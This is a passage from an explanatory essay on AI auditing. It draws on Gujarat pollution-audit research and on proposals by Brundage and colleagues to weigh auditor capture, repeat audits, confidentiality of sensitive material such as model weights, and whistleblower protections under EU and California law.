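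Gujarat already had rules against capture, as critics of auditing can fairly point out. An audit firm could not inspect the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strip dishonest auditors of their licences. The false reports continued until the researchers changed how auditors got their work and began repeating the auditors' measurements. Brundage and colleagues propose standardising contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, exploring other ways of paying auditors, and creating a body to audit them. A company could capture that body too, but both the auditor and the body would then have to fail for the public to be misled.

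A second organisation that repeats an audit can only catch errors it knows how to recognise. In Gujarat, the engineers and the auditors used the same standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was suspicious. Two honest AI auditors could reach very different conclusions by using different methods, so a dishonest one could blame a false finding on a difference in method. Repeating an audit would work best for narrow questions, such as whether a safeguard blocks a given set of requests or whether staff reviewed the code they said they had.

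### When secrecy protects the public

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information private. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the company's safeguards. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a biological weapon could help someone else build one. Publishing a security flaw before it is fixed could help attackers exploit it.

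Brundage and colleagues accept this, and suggest that a few auditors examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, and the public would get a shorter version. Laypeople would still have to trust someone's account of the full report, but others could check that person's pay, access and past accuracy.

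None of these reasons justifies an agreement like OpenAI's, which barred criticism of any kind. A company can protect its model weights and still let a former employee say that it skipped a safety test.

The harder case is an employee who believes that a model can help people make weapons and that the company is ignoring the problem. Telling the press might alert the people most likely to misuse the model, so it makes sense for the law to send the employee to the authorities first. The EU's directive protects an employee who goes public after the authorities fail to act, or without going to them first if the danger is imminent. California's act has no such provision.
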